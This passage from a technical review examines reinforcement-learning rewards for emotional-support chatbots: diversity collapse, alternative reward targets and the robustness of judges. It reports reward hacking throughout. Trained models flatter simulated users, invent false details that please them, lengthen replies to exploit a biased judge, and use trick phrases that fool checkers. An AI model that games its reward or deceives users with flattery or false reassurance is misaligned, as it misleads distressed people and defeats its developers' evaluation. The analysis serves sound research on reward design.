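Two equally rewarded replies have the same advantage, and while it is positive, the more common reply gets the larger push. Suppose two good replies with shares of 40% and 20% earn a reward of 1, and a poor reply with the remaining 40% earns 0. By the time the poor reply has fallen to 1%, the ratio between the good replies has grown from two to one to about eight to one, according to the equation. The good replies' advantage shrinks as the poor one disappears, so in this case the drift never quite stops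 but is slower than the exponential growth that Sinha and colleagues describe.

Real training also relies on small samples. A reply with a 1% chance of being sampled appears in only about 4% of DELTA's groups of four. In the other groups, updates can still change the reply's probability without any information about its quality.

GX-Chen and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model to write either 1 or 2, with the same reward for both. Across a range of KL strengths and random seeds, all but one of the ordinary runs ended up producing only one of the two numbers, usually 1, which the original model already favoured. At the optimum, the model would have kept its original ratio of ones to twos, so a run that settled on 2 must have lost variety through the training process itself.

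A penalty doesn't reliably prevent collapse in longer training either. Huang, Xu and Li (2026), in *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, trained Qwen and Phi models on tasks with checkable answers, using five versions of GRPO-style training, two of which had a KL or Jensen-Shannon penalty. In all five, accuracy on a mathematics test rose and then fell abruptly, which they attribute to the models losing all but one way of solving problems. They also prove that either penalty allows almost complete concentration once the reward gap is large enough relative to $\beta$. The falling accuracy made the problem visible, but a counselling model has no such score, and its EAS could stay high throughout.

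### What happened in emotional systems

The closest evidence on repetition comes from Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *PEER*. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model for emotional support, using GRPO with groups of four and no KL penalty. Before replying, the model analyses the conversation, infers the user's emotion and chooses a strategy. A learned judge rewards correct reasoning steps, a reply at least as good as a reference reply and the right format, but not similarity between the user's emotions and the reply's.

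Wang and colleagues observed increasingly repetitive replies late in training. Their remedy divides each reward $r_i$ by two redundancy factors:

$$\tilde r_i = \frac{r_i}{(1+\tau s_i^{\text{hi}})(1+\tau s_i^{\text{in}})}$$

The first factor grows with $s_i^{\text{hi}}$, the reply's average similarity in meaning to earlier messages in the conversation. The second grows with $s_i^{\text{in}}$, the reply's similarity to the other replies in the group. The coefficient $\tau$ is close to 1 for groups of ordinary replies but only 0.18 for groups whose replies average two words, so that the model can still say "hello" and "goodbye".

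| Version | Diversity | Empathy | Safety | Overlap between replies (Self-BLEU-1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model, ordinary prompt | 77.35 | 91.16 | 98.78 | 0.264 |
| Untrained model, structured prompt | 61.32 | 87.25 | 93.28 | 0.204 |
| Trained by imitation | 62.61 | 79.85 | 87.48 | 0.158 |
| After GRPO | 67.87 | 90.96 | 96.28 | 0.156 |
| After GRPO with the remedy | 78.45 | 92.65 | 91.64 | 0.151 |

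Two AI judges gave the first three scores, for which higher is better. Lower overlap means more variety. The remedy clearly raised the diversity score, although safety fell by almost five points. Diversity was higher after GRPO than after imitation alone, so these results don't show that GRPO reduced variety. The large drop came earlier, when the untrained model was prompted to reason in three steps. GRPO may still have reduced variety late in training after first increasing it, but showing that would require scores from versions saved during training.

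The remedy could help with a similarity reward, because the history term also penalizes copying the user. For example, an echo might have an EAS of 0.66 and a similarity of 0.8 to the earlier messages, while a reply that acknowledges the student's feelings and then comforts might have an EAS of 0.48 and a similarity of 0.3. With $\tau$ at 1, the history term reduces both rewards to about 0.37. However, similarity in meaning partly measures whether a reply stays on topic, so a relevant reply also loses some reward.

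In an older system, a model came to favour a few emotions. For *CheerBots*, Jhan, Liu and colleagues (2021) trained a small component to choose the emotion of each reply, while a separate, fixed model wrote the text. A simulated user then answered, and the reward was how much more pleasant the user's emotion had become. The component's choices were spread roughly evenly over the available emotions at first, but shifted towards joyful, proud and caring after reinforcement learning.

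Raters gave the best version 3.65 out of 5 for empathy, compared with 3.33 for the same kind of chatbot before reinforcement learning and 3.51 for human replies. But each one judged short, separate exchanges, so sameness across conversations would have been hard to notice. A similarity reward would probably not lead to the same three emotions, because its target changes with the user.

*DSPO* studies emotion recognition in images, not dialogue. Ye and colleagues argue that rewarding a single correct label causes mode collapse because it penalizes other plausible readings. Their model lists several candidate emotions before choosing one, and an extra reward favours candidates that bring the list closer to a target distribution. With four answers per image, average accuracy on unfamiliar datasets rose from 53.59% with ordinary GRPO to 60.86%. A separate check on visual evidence also changed,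 so the diversity reward may not account for the whole gain. The reward also applies to the emotions listed within one answer, so a model could still earn it by giving the same varied list every time.

### Measuring variety

Different measures of variety can produce opposite results. Distinct-n is the number of different n-word sequences divided by the total number of n-word sequences. Self-BLEU, used in the *PEER* comparison, measures how many word sequences each text shares with the others. A third measure represents each text's meaning as a list of numbers and averages the distances between these lists. *Stress-Testing Emotional Support Models* (2026) uses all three to compare simulated help-seekers, and adds a sentiment score because simulated people tend to be too cheerful.

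Distinct-n can overstate variety when it is calculated separately for each reply. If a model answers "I'm sorry" a hundred times, each reply gets a perfect Distinct-1 score, but the pooled replies contain only two different words out of 200 and score 0.01. Irrelevant text can also score well. In the *Empathy-R1* tests, the model EmoLLM scored only 0.004 for word overlap with reference answers, but its Distinct-1 score was 0.785, compared with 0.375 for the Empathy-R1 model. *Empathy-R1* argues that Distinct-1 should not be used alone.

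GX-Chen and colleagues also found that variety of wording and variety of meaning can move in opposite directions. They used GRPO to train a small Qwen model on open-ended user requests with a learned preference reward. The variety of word sequences rose from 0.413 to 0.497, while the variety of meanings fell from 0.220 to 0.193. Someone who measured only word sequences would have concluded that training made the model more varied.

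For emotional support, the variety of conversational moves may matter most. *Discourse Diversity in Multi-Turn Empathic Dialogue* (2026) measured how often models repeat moves such as reassuring or asking a question from one turn to the next. Models trained only for quality, or for quality plus varied wording, had high empathy scores but still repeated the same moves. A model rewarded for a greater mix of moves within each turn packed more of them into each reply, talked more about itself and scored lower on empathy than the untrained model.

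### Which remedies fit a similarity reward

Some remedies preserve variety only among replies that already score well. The method that GX-Chen and colleagues propose gives extra reward to rare replies above a quality threshold. If $z$ is a common good reply and $y$ a rarer one, the new reward for $y$ is

$$\bar r(y) = r(z) + \beta\ln\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(z)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

At the optimum, all replies above the threshold are then equally likely. In the test with the numbers 1 and 2, many runs learned to produce both about equally often. With a similarity reward, however, only the closest matches would pass the threshold. The model would learn many ways to mirror the student, but comforting replies, which have a similarity of 0.21, would still disappear.

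Sinha and colleagues instead divide each reward by how often that outcome appears in the group. In theory, each outcome's share then becomes proportional to its reward. In the student example, 55% of replies would be mirroring, 32% mixed and 13% comforting, so comforting replies would not disappear. But free-text replies almost never repeat exactly, so developers would first have to decide which replies count as the same.

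*DyJR*, the method for mathematics and code, keeps successful answers from the last eight training steps and penalizes the model for making them much less likely. The penalty uses the Jensen-Shannon divergence to compare policies, not emotions. *DyJR* raised a 4-billion-parameter model's average accuracy on six mathematics tests from 29.8% to 34.1%, while rewarding more random output gave 29.7%. When answers were kept for 64 steps, the average was only 30.9%, apparently because old answers became less useful. *DyJR* can store correct answers because a program checks them. For counselling, someone would have to decide which replies are worth keeping, and choosing them by EAS would again preserve only those that closely match the user's emotions.

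The method of Huang, Xu and Li fits better because it specifies the alternatives in advance. During training, another model suggests several ways to solve each problem, and the model being trained generates a separate group of answers for each way. A counselling version could have separate groups for asking a question, acknowledging feelings and comforting. If GRPO compared replies only within each group, it would score a comforting reply relative to other comforting replies instead of a mirroring one. But the similarity reward would still favour the saddest comforting reply in the group.

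No study appears to have measured the variety of replies under a similarity reward. The *DELTA* paper reports counselling quality and EAS before and after GRPO, but neither would show a loss of variety. Researchers could use the model before and after GRPO to generate 20 replies to each of 100 clients, then have readers label the conversational moves in each reply. They should compare replies to different clients with similar emotions as well as replies to the same client, because a model with one stock phrase for each emotion might respond almost identically to two clients grieving very different losses.

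## Rewards that aim at a different emotional target

Developers can keep reinforcement learning but change the reward so that a comforting reply scores higher than one that mirrors the user's emotions. They can score the reply against a human listener's reply, a more positive emotional state, the user's reaction or written criteria for good support, instead of the user's current emotions.

### A human listener's reply

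The smallest change keeps DELTA's similarity formula but replaces the user's emotion distribution with that of a human reply to the same message. ETHREED, an empathetic dialogue system, similarly constrains its policy with the listener's true emotion distribution. Suppose a friend told the student, "I'm so sorry. Come over tonight if you like," and the classifier returned 0.3 sadness, 0.2 neutral and 0.5 caring. The comforting reply would then score 0.78, the evenly mixed one 0.60, the neutral one 0.36 and the mirroring one 0.33. Human listeners often don't mirror, so with this target, mirroring should fairly often no longer score highest.

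But the friend might just as well have asked, "When are the resits?" If that question has the same emotion distribution as the reply giving the resit dates, that neutral reply scores 1 and the comforting one only 0.43. A single reference means that every reply is judged against just one of several good answers. Developers could collect several human replies to each message and reward the model for matching the closest one, but this requires people to write more replies.

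EmpRL, the system by Ma and colleagues, also compares the model's reply with a human's, but on how it conveys empathy. Three classifiers grade both replies for emotional reaction, for interpretation (showing an understanding of the user's experience) and for exploration (asking about it). Each grade is "no", "weak" or "strong". The reward is

$$r = \exp\Big(-\sum_i \text{CrossEntropy}(\hat l_i,\, l_i)\Big)$$

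where $l_i$ is the human reply's grade on mechanism $i$ and $\hat l_i$ is the classifier's prediction for the model's reply. The cross-entropy is minus the logarithm of the probability that the prediction gives to the human's grade, so the reward is simply the product of three probabilities. With 0.8, 0.7 and 0.9, it is 0.50. If the last one falls to 0.1, the reward drops to 0.06.

These grades don't record which emotion a reply expresses. "I'm scared for you, and now I'm crying too" and "I'm sorry, stay with a friend tonight" might both count as strong emotional reactions, and would then get the same reward.

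A reply that shows more empathy than the human reply also loses reward, even if the human reply was poor. In the 3,084 Reddit exchanges that Ma and colleagues used to train the classifiers, 84% of the responses contained no interpretation. If the reference replies are similar, a model that never interprets anything will usually match them on that mechanism, and so may score well by leaving interpretation out.

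PPO training raised EmpRL's agreement with human replies from 65.70 to 69.43, but the classifiers that computed this score also computed the reward. Three raters from the research team gave EmpRL 3.73 out of 5 for empathy, compared with 3.20 for a fine-tuned Llama 3 model about 36 times its size and 4.19 for GPT-3.5. They did not rate the model before reinforcement learning, so the ratings don't show how much the reward contributed. Without the KL penalty, the text became less fluent as training continued, and Ma and colleagues reported results for that version after 600 steps instead of 1,600.

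### A more positive reply

A distance treats a reply that is more cheerful than the user the same as one that is equally far away in the gloomy direction. Giving the distance a sign removes this symmetry. Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Facilitating Multi-turn Emotional Support Conversation with Positive Emotion Elicitation*, did this for an older system called SUPPORTER. Let $f$ be a classifier's score for positive emotion, $c_t$ the user's message at turn $t$, and $T$ the current turn out of a maximum of 10. One part of the reward is

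$$r_1 = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \cos\!\Big(\frac{\pi}{2}\cdot\frac{t}{10}\Big)\,\big(f(y) - f(c_t)\big)$$

The reward $r_1$ is positive when the reply is more positive than the user has been. Because the sum gains a term each turn, an extra unit of positivity adds 0.99 to the reward at the first turn and 5.85 at the tenth. Zhou and colleagues wanted this increase because empathy should dominate early and encouragement later. But $r_1$ doesn't limit cheerfulness, so even at the first turn "Come on, cheer up!" scores higher than the comforting reply.

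The limit comes from a part that compares the reply with the user's next message, $c_f$:

$$r_2 = \cos\!\Big(\frac{\pi}{2}\cdot\frac{T}{10}\Big)\cos\!\Big(\frac{\pi}{2}\,\big|f(y) - f(c_f)\big|\Big)$$

This reward also measures similarity, but its target is the user's future positivity, and it has ten times the weight of $r_1$. If only caring counts as positive in the student example and the student's next message is still entirely sad, the published weights give the neutral and mirroring replies 0.99 each, the mixed reply 0.94 and the comforting reply 0.64. If the next message instead has a positivity of 0.6, the comforting reply scores 1.05 and ranks first. In a recorded conversation, however, the user wrote that next message in response to a human supporter's reply, not to the model's.

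Setting the derivative of the two weighted parts to zero gives the reply that scores highest on them, which is 0.04 more positive than the user's next message at turn 1, 0.26 more at turn 5 and 0.55 more at turn 7. From turn 8 onwards, the most positive reply possible always scores highest, because the factor in front of $r_2$ is so small. Zhou and colleagues meant the reply to move closer to the user's next emotion late in the conversation, but the printed factor moves it further away. The full reward also has two terms for coherence, which may partly limit this positivity.

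An older chatbot scored 0.658 on $r_1$, second only to SUPPORTER's 0.743, which Zhou and colleagues attributed to the chatbot's generic lines, such as "I am glad I could help you". When they skipped the initial fine-tuning on human conversations, SUPPORTER greedily optimized for the rewards and its dialogue got worse. Three crowd workers who chatted with the finished system found it more supportive than a system without these rewards in 59.2% of comparisons and less supportive in 34.1%. The two systems also differed in design, and the workers did not try SUPPORTER without the emotional rewards.

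### The user's reaction

A more direct approach rewards a reply when the user feels better afterwards. Real users can't answer thousands of candidate replies, so a language model plays the user. *All Learning Has an Emotional Basis, So Does Task-Oriented Dialogue* applies this to a system that helps people book hotels and find restaurants. The system samples several replies to one message, and the simulated user's emotional reaction to each counts as +1, 0 or −1. The "emotion advantage" is GRPO's advantage calculated from these values. Because only three values are possible, the calculation can't magnify a difference of a hundredth between two replies. Training skips groups in which every reply gets the same value.

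With a Llama model, training on this reward alone raised users' simulated sentiment from 0.342 to 0.404, but the share of completed tasks fell from 54.7% to 49.0%. The replies also omitted or invented more details. Apparently false information can please the simulated user, just as the student would cheer up on hearing that there is a resit next week even if there isn't one. With a Phi model, the same reward slightly raised task success, so the effect on task success depends on the model. Adding a reward for finishing the task raised the Llama system's completion rate to 58.0%, with sentiment at 0.352. People who used that version rated their mood afterwards at 4.22 out of 5, against 4.05 for a version without emotion modelling or reinforcement learning, although there were only about 100 ratings of each.

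RLVER, by Wang and colleagues, uses only the simulated user's mood at the end of the conversation, $e_T$, on a scale from 0 to 100:

$$r = \frac{e_T}{100}$$

Each simulated user has a personality, a background, a goal and a hidden intention. After every reply, it writes down its reasons and updates its mood. Training with these simulated users raised a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's score from 13.3 to 79.2 on a test that uses the same kind of simulated user.

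During training, the model began to praise users more and show deeper empathy, while advice stayed rare. Models that did not reason in writing before replying tended to settle on phrases such as "I'm here for you". The comforting reply to the student would probably do well, and so might "You're obviously brilliant, and that exam was unfair." Wang and colleagues call the reward verifiable because the simulator reaches each change of mood through explicit reasoning steps. But the simulator is a language model, and its reasons can be easy to follow without resembling a real student's.

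Wang and colleagues found that training with a simulated user that was harder to please, a seemingly obvious remedy for flattery, produced a worse model. The harder user accepted 33.1% of the model's strategies, compared with 52.4% for the easier one. The model trained with the harder user scored 66.4 on the original test, while the model trained with the easier user scored 79.2. When the harder user served as the test, the scores were 44.7 and 59.6. The researchers suspect that strict users give too little useful feedback to a model that is still learning.

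A final mood doesn't show which reply helped. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *MICA*, therefore reward each turn. A judge tracks how much the user still needs understanding ($x$), emotional validation ($y$) and help to move forward ($z$), and the reward is the drop in distance to the point where all three needs are zero:

$$r_t = \sqrt{x_{t-1}^2+y_{t-1}^2+z_{t-1}^2} - \sqrt{x_t^2+y_t^2+z_t^2}$$

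Suppose the student starts at 6 for understanding, 8 for validation and 0 for help, a distance of 10. A reply that lowers the need for validation by 4 earns 2.79, while one that lowers the need for understanding by 4 earns 1.75, so working on the greater need earns more. The rewards over the whole conversation add up to the starting distance minus the final one, so a model gains nothing overall by upsetting the student and then repairing the damage.

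Zhang and colleagues raised a 7-billion-parameter model's score from 15.7 to 58.2 on EMPA, a test of multi-turn support. Ordinary GRPO, using the sum of the same turn rewards, reached 28.2. This comparison supports their way of assigning credit to turns, but it can't show that their target is better than another. They also trained versions with three different judges, and the scores stayed between 56.8 and 59.5. The model therefore probably didn't just learn one judge's quirks, though all three judges could share a bias.

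Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *EIBench*, track two things about the simulated user, negative emotion $a$ and the relationship $s$, both from 0 to 100. Each scenario defines a starting state, a realistic success and a failure, which count as 0, +1 and −1. Take the student who missed a resit because the assistant gave the wrong date. Anger might start at 80 with success at 30, and trust at 10 with success at 50. If the conversation ends with anger at 55 and trust at 20, the model has covered half of one distance and a quarter of the other, so the outcome is 0.375. During training, each turn also earns

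$$r_t = \frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{-\Delta a_t}{100} + \frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{\Delta s_t}{100}$$

An irritable reply, which came out at 0.90 on similarity, would presumably increase the anger and lose reward here.

All 15 models that Zhu and colleagues tested scored below zero in scenes where the user pushes against a limit the model has to keep. The formula has no separate term for keeping that limit, so a model could improve its score by giving in, unless the simulated user's instructions prevent it.

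Simulators also rank models from their own family higher. Qwen3-Max ranked third when it played the user and eleventh when DeepSeek-V4-Pro did. DeepSeek-V4-Pro ranked second with itself as the simulator and tenth with Qwen3-Max. When models from the simulator's own family were excluded, the two simulators' rankings correlated at 0.93 with each other, and at 0.82 and 0.70 with people's choices in more than 4,000 comparisons.

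Training on this reward raised the score of Qwen3-8B, the model family and size that DELTA uses, from −22.4 to +22.4 with the simulator used in training and from −23.7 to +16.6 with the other simulator. About nine tenths of the gain carried over, so most of it was not specific to the training simulator. GRPO can magnify small differences in reward, and Zhu and colleagues limited this by never letting the standard deviation in the denominator fall below 0.1. When they trained without that floor, the final score was 14.4 instead of 22.4. A similarity reward could use a floor too, adjusted to its narrower range.

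### A judge with written criteria

Developers can also describe good support in words and have a language model grade each reply. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *PERM*, ask the judge for three scores between 0 and 1. They cover whether the model has understood the user, whether the reply expresses that understanding well and whether the user would feel supported. A fourth score, $r_{\text{by}}$, takes a bystander's view of clarity, accuracy, repetition and flattery:

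$$r = \frac{3}{\frac{1}{r_{\text{und}}}+\frac{1}{r_{\text{exp}}}+\frac{1}{r_{\text{rec}}}} + 0.5\,(r_{\text{by}} - 1)$$

The fraction is a harmonic mean, which stays low if any one score is low. Suppose the mirroring reply gets 1 for understanding, 0.75 for expression and 0.25 for how the student would receive it. The ordinary average is 0.67, but the harmonic mean is 0.47. A bystander score of 0.8 then lowers the result by another 0.1.

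The understanding score applies to an analysis that the model writes before replying, so the model can earn part of its reward with text that is not in the reply. The expression and reception scores limit how far this goes. The bystander score was useful. When Wang and colleagues removed it, ratings for warmth rose from 12.7 to 13.1 out of 20, while practical emotional intelligence fell from 13.4 to 12.5. The model had apparently learned to raise the judge's scores by sounding warmer.

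In a blind study, 68 participants chose which model showed more empathy. On everyday conversations, they chose the *PERM* model over the untrained model 62.5% of the time, and over a model trained with a general preference reward exactly half the time. On harder social scenarios, they chose it over the latter two thirds of the time.

Fixed criteria have trouble with a student who needs comfort tonight and dates tomorrow. CARE, the method of Huang and colleagues, writes new criteria at each turn under three headings, $d$: understanding, emotional validation and help to move forward. The reward weights the average score $\bar s_d$ under each heading:

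$$r = \sum_d w_d\,\bar s_d \qquad \text{with} \qquad \sum_d w_d = 1$$

| Reply | Understanding | Validation | Help | Reward tonight (weights 0.2, 0.6, 0.2) | Reward tomorrow (weights 0.2, 0.2, 0.6) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comforting | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.68 | 0.48 |
| Mirroring | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.36 | 0.16 |
| Neutral, with resit dates | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.24 | 0.52 |

With these invented scores, the comforting reply scores higher tonight and the one with the resit dates scores higher tomorrow, although neither reply has changed in quality. The weights come from a model that Huang and colleagues trained on about 1,500 sets of criteria and 2,800 pairs of replies compared by people. All replies in a group face the same criteria, and the criteria writer stays fixed while the dialogue model learns. But the next criteria depend on the conversation so far, including the dialogue model's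 own replies, so the model could learn to steer towards turns where the criteria are easy to satisfy.

### What the alternatives cost

| Target | Reply favoured for the student | What training needs |
|---|---|---|
| The student's own emotions | Mirroring | An emotion classifier |
| A human listener's reply | Whichever is closest to what that person said | A good human reply to every message |
| A more positive state | Comforting, or plain cheerfulness | A positivity classifier and, in SUPPORTER, the student's next message |
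| The student's reaction | Probably comforting, or flattery | A believable simulated student |
| Written criteria | Comforting tonight, the dates tomorrow | A judge model and criteria that fit the situation |

The similarity reward is by far the easiest to compute. It works on any recorded message, and a small classifier can score a reply in a fraction of a second. *MICA* uses a 235-billion-parameter model to play the user and judge up to 30 turns, and *PERM* needs four judgments for every reply. The similarity reward also doesn't directly reward false reassurance, as the reaction-based rewards can. Promising a resit that doesn't exist can't improve the target, so the promise raises the score only if its tone happens to match the student's emotion.

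The closest thing to a comparison under equal conditions comes from Huang and colleagues, who used the same 7-billion-parameter Qwen model throughout. They also put CARE's reward into the RLVER and *MICA* training procedures in place of the original rewards. SentientBench is the simulated-user test on which RLVER did so well, and EQ-Bench3 tests emotional intelligence through role-play and analysis. DeepSeek-V4-Pro judged the first three columns of results:

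| Training | SentientBench | EQ-Bench3 | EMPA | EMPA, judged by GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.14 | 42.53 | 15.38 | 22.97 |
| *PERM* | 9.57 | 49.07 | 17.21 | 17.29 |
| RLVER | 46.53 | 44.23 | 26.05 | 19.19 |
| RLVER with CARE's reward | 91.41 | 55.88 | 95.77 | 38.44 |
| *MICA* | 78.98 | 51.47 | 52.10 | 25.42 |
| *MICA* with CARE's reward | 87.40 | 57.53 | 94.84 | 36.70 |

*PERM* and RLVER each seem to improve models mainly on tests that resemble their training. *PERM* trains on single replies and hardly improves results with simulated users, while RLVER trains with simulated users and hardly improves results on EQ-Bench3. The rows with CARE's reward are a better test of the emotional target because the rest of the training procedure stays the same, and CARE does best in every column.

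CARE's lead on EMPA probably overstates its advantage, since EMPA measures the same three kinds of empathy that CARE rewards. A smaller DeepSeek model also scored the replies during CARE's training, which may have led to replies that score well with the DeepSeek judge. None of these runs used a similarity reward or human reference replies, so they can't show where DELTA's target would rank. The size of CARE's gain also depends heavily on the judge. The same trained model scored 95.77 on EMPA with DeepSeek-V4-Pro as the judge and 38.44 with GPT-5.5.

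## What the tests of robustness show

The only published before-and-after results for a similarity reward appear to come from DELTA, and they are limited. A companion chatbot trained on learned empathy scores provides better evidence of how emotional rewards fail, though its reward did not compare emotions.

### DELTA before and after training

Gemini 2.0 Flash judged the counselling quality of DELTA's replies before and after GRPO:

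| Score | Before GRPO | After GRPO | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | 47.43 | 48.48 | +1.05 |
| Professionalism | 80.10 | 82.28 | +2.18 |
| Authenticity | 76.05 | 78.48 | +2.43 |
| Safety | 100.00 | 100.00 | 0 |
| Average | 75.89 | 77.31 | +1.42 |

The EAS also rose for the client's words, voice and face, but it would have risen even if the model had learned to exploit the emotion classifier.

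The only independent evidence left is the 1.42-point gain in the judge's score. That is small, a little over half of the 2.57 points that the DELTA workflow had already added to the same model without training. The comparison has no margins of error, so some of the gain could be due to chance. The main paper contains no human ratings, no measure of variety and no test for gaming. According to the paper, its online supplement contains prompt templates, field definitions and preprocessing details.

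Language models used as judges may overrate empathy. In *When Can We Trust LLMs in Mental Health?*, Badawi, Rahimi and colleagues (2025) had three people with psychiatric training and four language models rate the same ten replies to each of 1,000 counselling messages. On a five-point scale, the models scored empathy 0.58 to 0.82 points higher than the experts did. The gap was 0.70 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash, a later relative of DELTA's judge.

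If the judge were equally generous throughout, the generosity would cancel out in a before-and-after comparison, so it matters more whether the judge ranks models correctly. On a measure of consistency where 1 is perfect, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.84 for empathy, but Badawi and colleagues could compare only nine models, and the plausible range was 0.40 to 0.92. It scored 0.38 for safety, partly because the experts gave every model a high average, between 4.46 and 4.96, which left little difference to rank. DELTA's perfect safety scores have the same problem, because they could not have shown an improvement and might have missed a small decline.

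A judge may also miss the same faults as the classifier. *Exploring Safety Alignment Evaluation of LLMs in Chinese Mental Health Dialogues* (2025) found that its judge gave replies credit for empathy even when it was stereotyped or superficial. A stock phrase could then raise both the EAS and the judge's score, and the two would seem to confirm each other.

Human annotators do not always see the differences that AI judges find. In a blind test by Huang and colleagues, fifteen annotators with psychology-related backgrounds picked the best of three replies. They chose the model trained with CARE's criteria 51.5% of the time, *MICA* 23.9% and RLVER 24.6%. They agreed with the AI judges about the winner but chose *MICA* and RLVER about equally often, although *MICA* had scored far higher on SentientBench. This may be partly because the annotators saw single replies, while SentientBench covers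 whole conversations.

### Does the EAS track quality?

Yang and colleagues present the EAS as predictive of counselling quality. Among the six models that received only a prompt, the correlation was −0.77. Splitting the EAS into its three parts shows where that comes from:

| Model, prompt only | Quality | Similarity to words | Similarity to voice | Similarity to face |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 80.07 | 51.68 | 33.84 | 29.37 |
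| GPT-4o | 73.54 | 40.96 | 37.73 | 31.87 |
| Qwen3 8B | 73.32 | 49.61 | 38.48 | 31.07 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 70.68 | 48.25 | 36.67 | 30.45 |
| Mistral 7B | 66.06 | 45.83 | 45.84 | 40.84 |
| Hunyuan 7B | 60.01 | 52.15 | 41.32 | 35.19 |
| Correlation with quality | | −0.11 | −0.77 | −0.69 |

Similarity to the client's words is almost unrelated to quality. The negative relationship comes from similarity to the client's voice and face, which together make up two thirds of the reward. The weakest counsellors matched the voice and face best, perhaps because vague or neutral replies match a composed face.

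None of this is firm. An approximate 95% interval for a correlation $r$ across $n$ models is

$$\tanh\!\left(\operatorname{artanh}(r) \pm \frac{1.96}{\sqrt{n-3}}\right)$$

With $n = 6$, the intervals are enormous:

| Comparison across the six models | Correlation of EAS with quality | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | −0.77 | −0.97 to 0.12 |
| With the DELTA workflow | −0.31 | −0.90 to 0.67 |
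| Change from adding the workflow | 0.06 | −0.79 to 0.83 |

All three intervals include zero. Leaving out Mistral and Hunyuan moves the first correlation from −0.77 to −0.06, so these two weak models account for nearly all of it. The results from the six models therefore don't establish that a high EAS goes with bad counselling, but they don't support the claim that it goes with good counselling either. The third row, which compares each model with itself, shows no relationship. For example, Mistral's quality improved more than Qwen3's, although Mistral's EAS fell and Qwen3's rose.

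Even a strong positive correlation would have been weak evidence that EAS works as a training reward, because none of these six models had been trained to raise it. A score can track quality well until it becomes the training target.

### Echo-N1: accurate scorers that failed in training

The most detailed stress test of an emotional reward is in *Echo-N1*, a report on a companion chatbot. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025), several of whom later worked on *MICA*, trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with learned judges of empathy and human-like style. The empathy judge compares the chatbot's reply with a reference reply to the same conversation and gives 1 if the chatbot's is better and 0 if not.

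The team trained two empathy judges on the same pairs of better and worse replies. The first is a fine-tuned version of WorldPM, a 72-billion-parameter model that returns a single number. The second is a 32-billion-parameter generative model, which writes out its reasoning before choosing between two replies.

| Judge | Accuracy on familiar kinds of reply | Accuracy on another model's replies | What happened in training |
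|---|---|---|---|
| WorldPM, single number | 98.00% | 78.29% | Replies soon grew to the maximum length |
| Generative | 93.30% | 69.00% | Reward rose steadily |

The generative judge's test was stricter because it had to choose the correct reply with the pair shown in both orders. Still, choosing the judge with the higher accuracy would have meant choosing the one that failed.

WorldPM failed because the better reply in its training pairs was usually also the longer one, so it learned to rely on length. Length also predicts the better reply in test pairs from the same source, which is how a flawed judge can score 98% on them. During training, however, a chatbot can make any reply longer without making it better.

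Zhang and colleagues then tried two fixes on WorldPM. The first replaced the raw score with the probability that the reply beats a reference reply, which delayed the start of exploitation from about 3,000 samples to about 4,000. The second turned that probability into a yes-or-no reward, which also delayed exploitation, but neither fix prevented it.

The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of having a judge reason before it scores, because the stable run combined the generative judge with a reference reply, a yes-or-no reward and the additional reward for human-like style. Evidence from mathematics suggests that judges that reason first can be easier to fool. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies of faulty rewards, describes one in which simple patterns fooled generative checkers in up to 77.9% of cases, while checkers that only output a score were robust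 to them.

The two judges of human-like style are more relevant to DELTA. One received only the reply, and the other also received the conversation. Their accuracy on ordinary test examples was almost the same, at 90.83% without the conversation and 89.45% with it. On a harder test, made of odd replies that a general-purpose judge had wrongly accepted in an earlier training run, the judge without the conversation scored 90.6% and the judge with it scored only 31.3%.

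Yet the judge without context failed badly in training, where the chatbot learned to write phrases that sounded natural but did not follow from the conversation. Zhang and colleagues considered the context-aware judge the only usable one, despite its poor result on the harder test. That test used tricks that had worked on a different judge, so it could not reveal which tricks would work on the judge being tested. DELTA's text classifier also receives only the reply, so a chatbot could exploit it in the same way.

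The finished chatbot succeeded in 14 of 30 simulated conversations, compared with none for the original Qwen3 model. However, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored those conversations, and it had also helped write the judge's training data and supplied the reference replies. The chatbot may partly have learned to write replies that Gemini rates highly.

### Why accuracy on fixed data does not predict robustness

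Accuracy is the chance that a scorer ranks two replies correctly:

$$\text{accuracy} = P_{(y,\,y') \sim D}\big[\,\text{the scorer ranks } y \text{ and } y' \text{ as a perfect judge would}\,\big]$$

The result depends on $D$, the set of pairs in the test. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that benchmark pairs come from other models, whereas in training the scorer rates only the current policy's outputs. These outputs can differ greatly from the benchmark pairs.

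Suppose one reply in a thousand contains a trick that earns a reward of 1, while ordinary replies, all of them better, earn about 0.5. If the scorer is otherwise perfect, it errs only on pairs with exactly one trick reply. These are 0.2% of all pairs, so its accuracy is 99.8%. Under a KL penalty with $\beta$ at 0.04, the best policy multiplies the odds of a trick reply by $e^{0.5/0.04}$, or about 268,000. Trick replies therefore go from 0.1% of the output to 99.6%, even though the scorer is unchanged.

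Training reaches that point only if the policy stumbles on the trick often enough. Gupta and Joshi describe an arithmetic experiment in which researchers deliberately planted such flaws. When the checker accepted any answer containing the word "python", the share of correct answers ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a sound checker. When it accepted any answer that opened with "Certainly", accuracy levelled off at 64.3%. A flaw that worked only half the time did not cause this damage, because the policy gained too little from it. The damage depended on how much the trick raised the reward, multiplied by how often the untrained model already used it.

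Random mistakes are far less dangerous. In another study in the same review, a Qwen model scored 72.02% on a mathematics test after training with the rewards reversed for 40% of the questions, compared with 75.85% with correct rewards. Yet even very rare errors can ruin a model if they follow a pattern that it can learn to produce. For an emotion classifier, whether such a pattern exists matters more than the average error against human raters.

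A scorer's errors also change as the policy improves. One checker in the review rejected 68% of the wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% of those from a stronger one.

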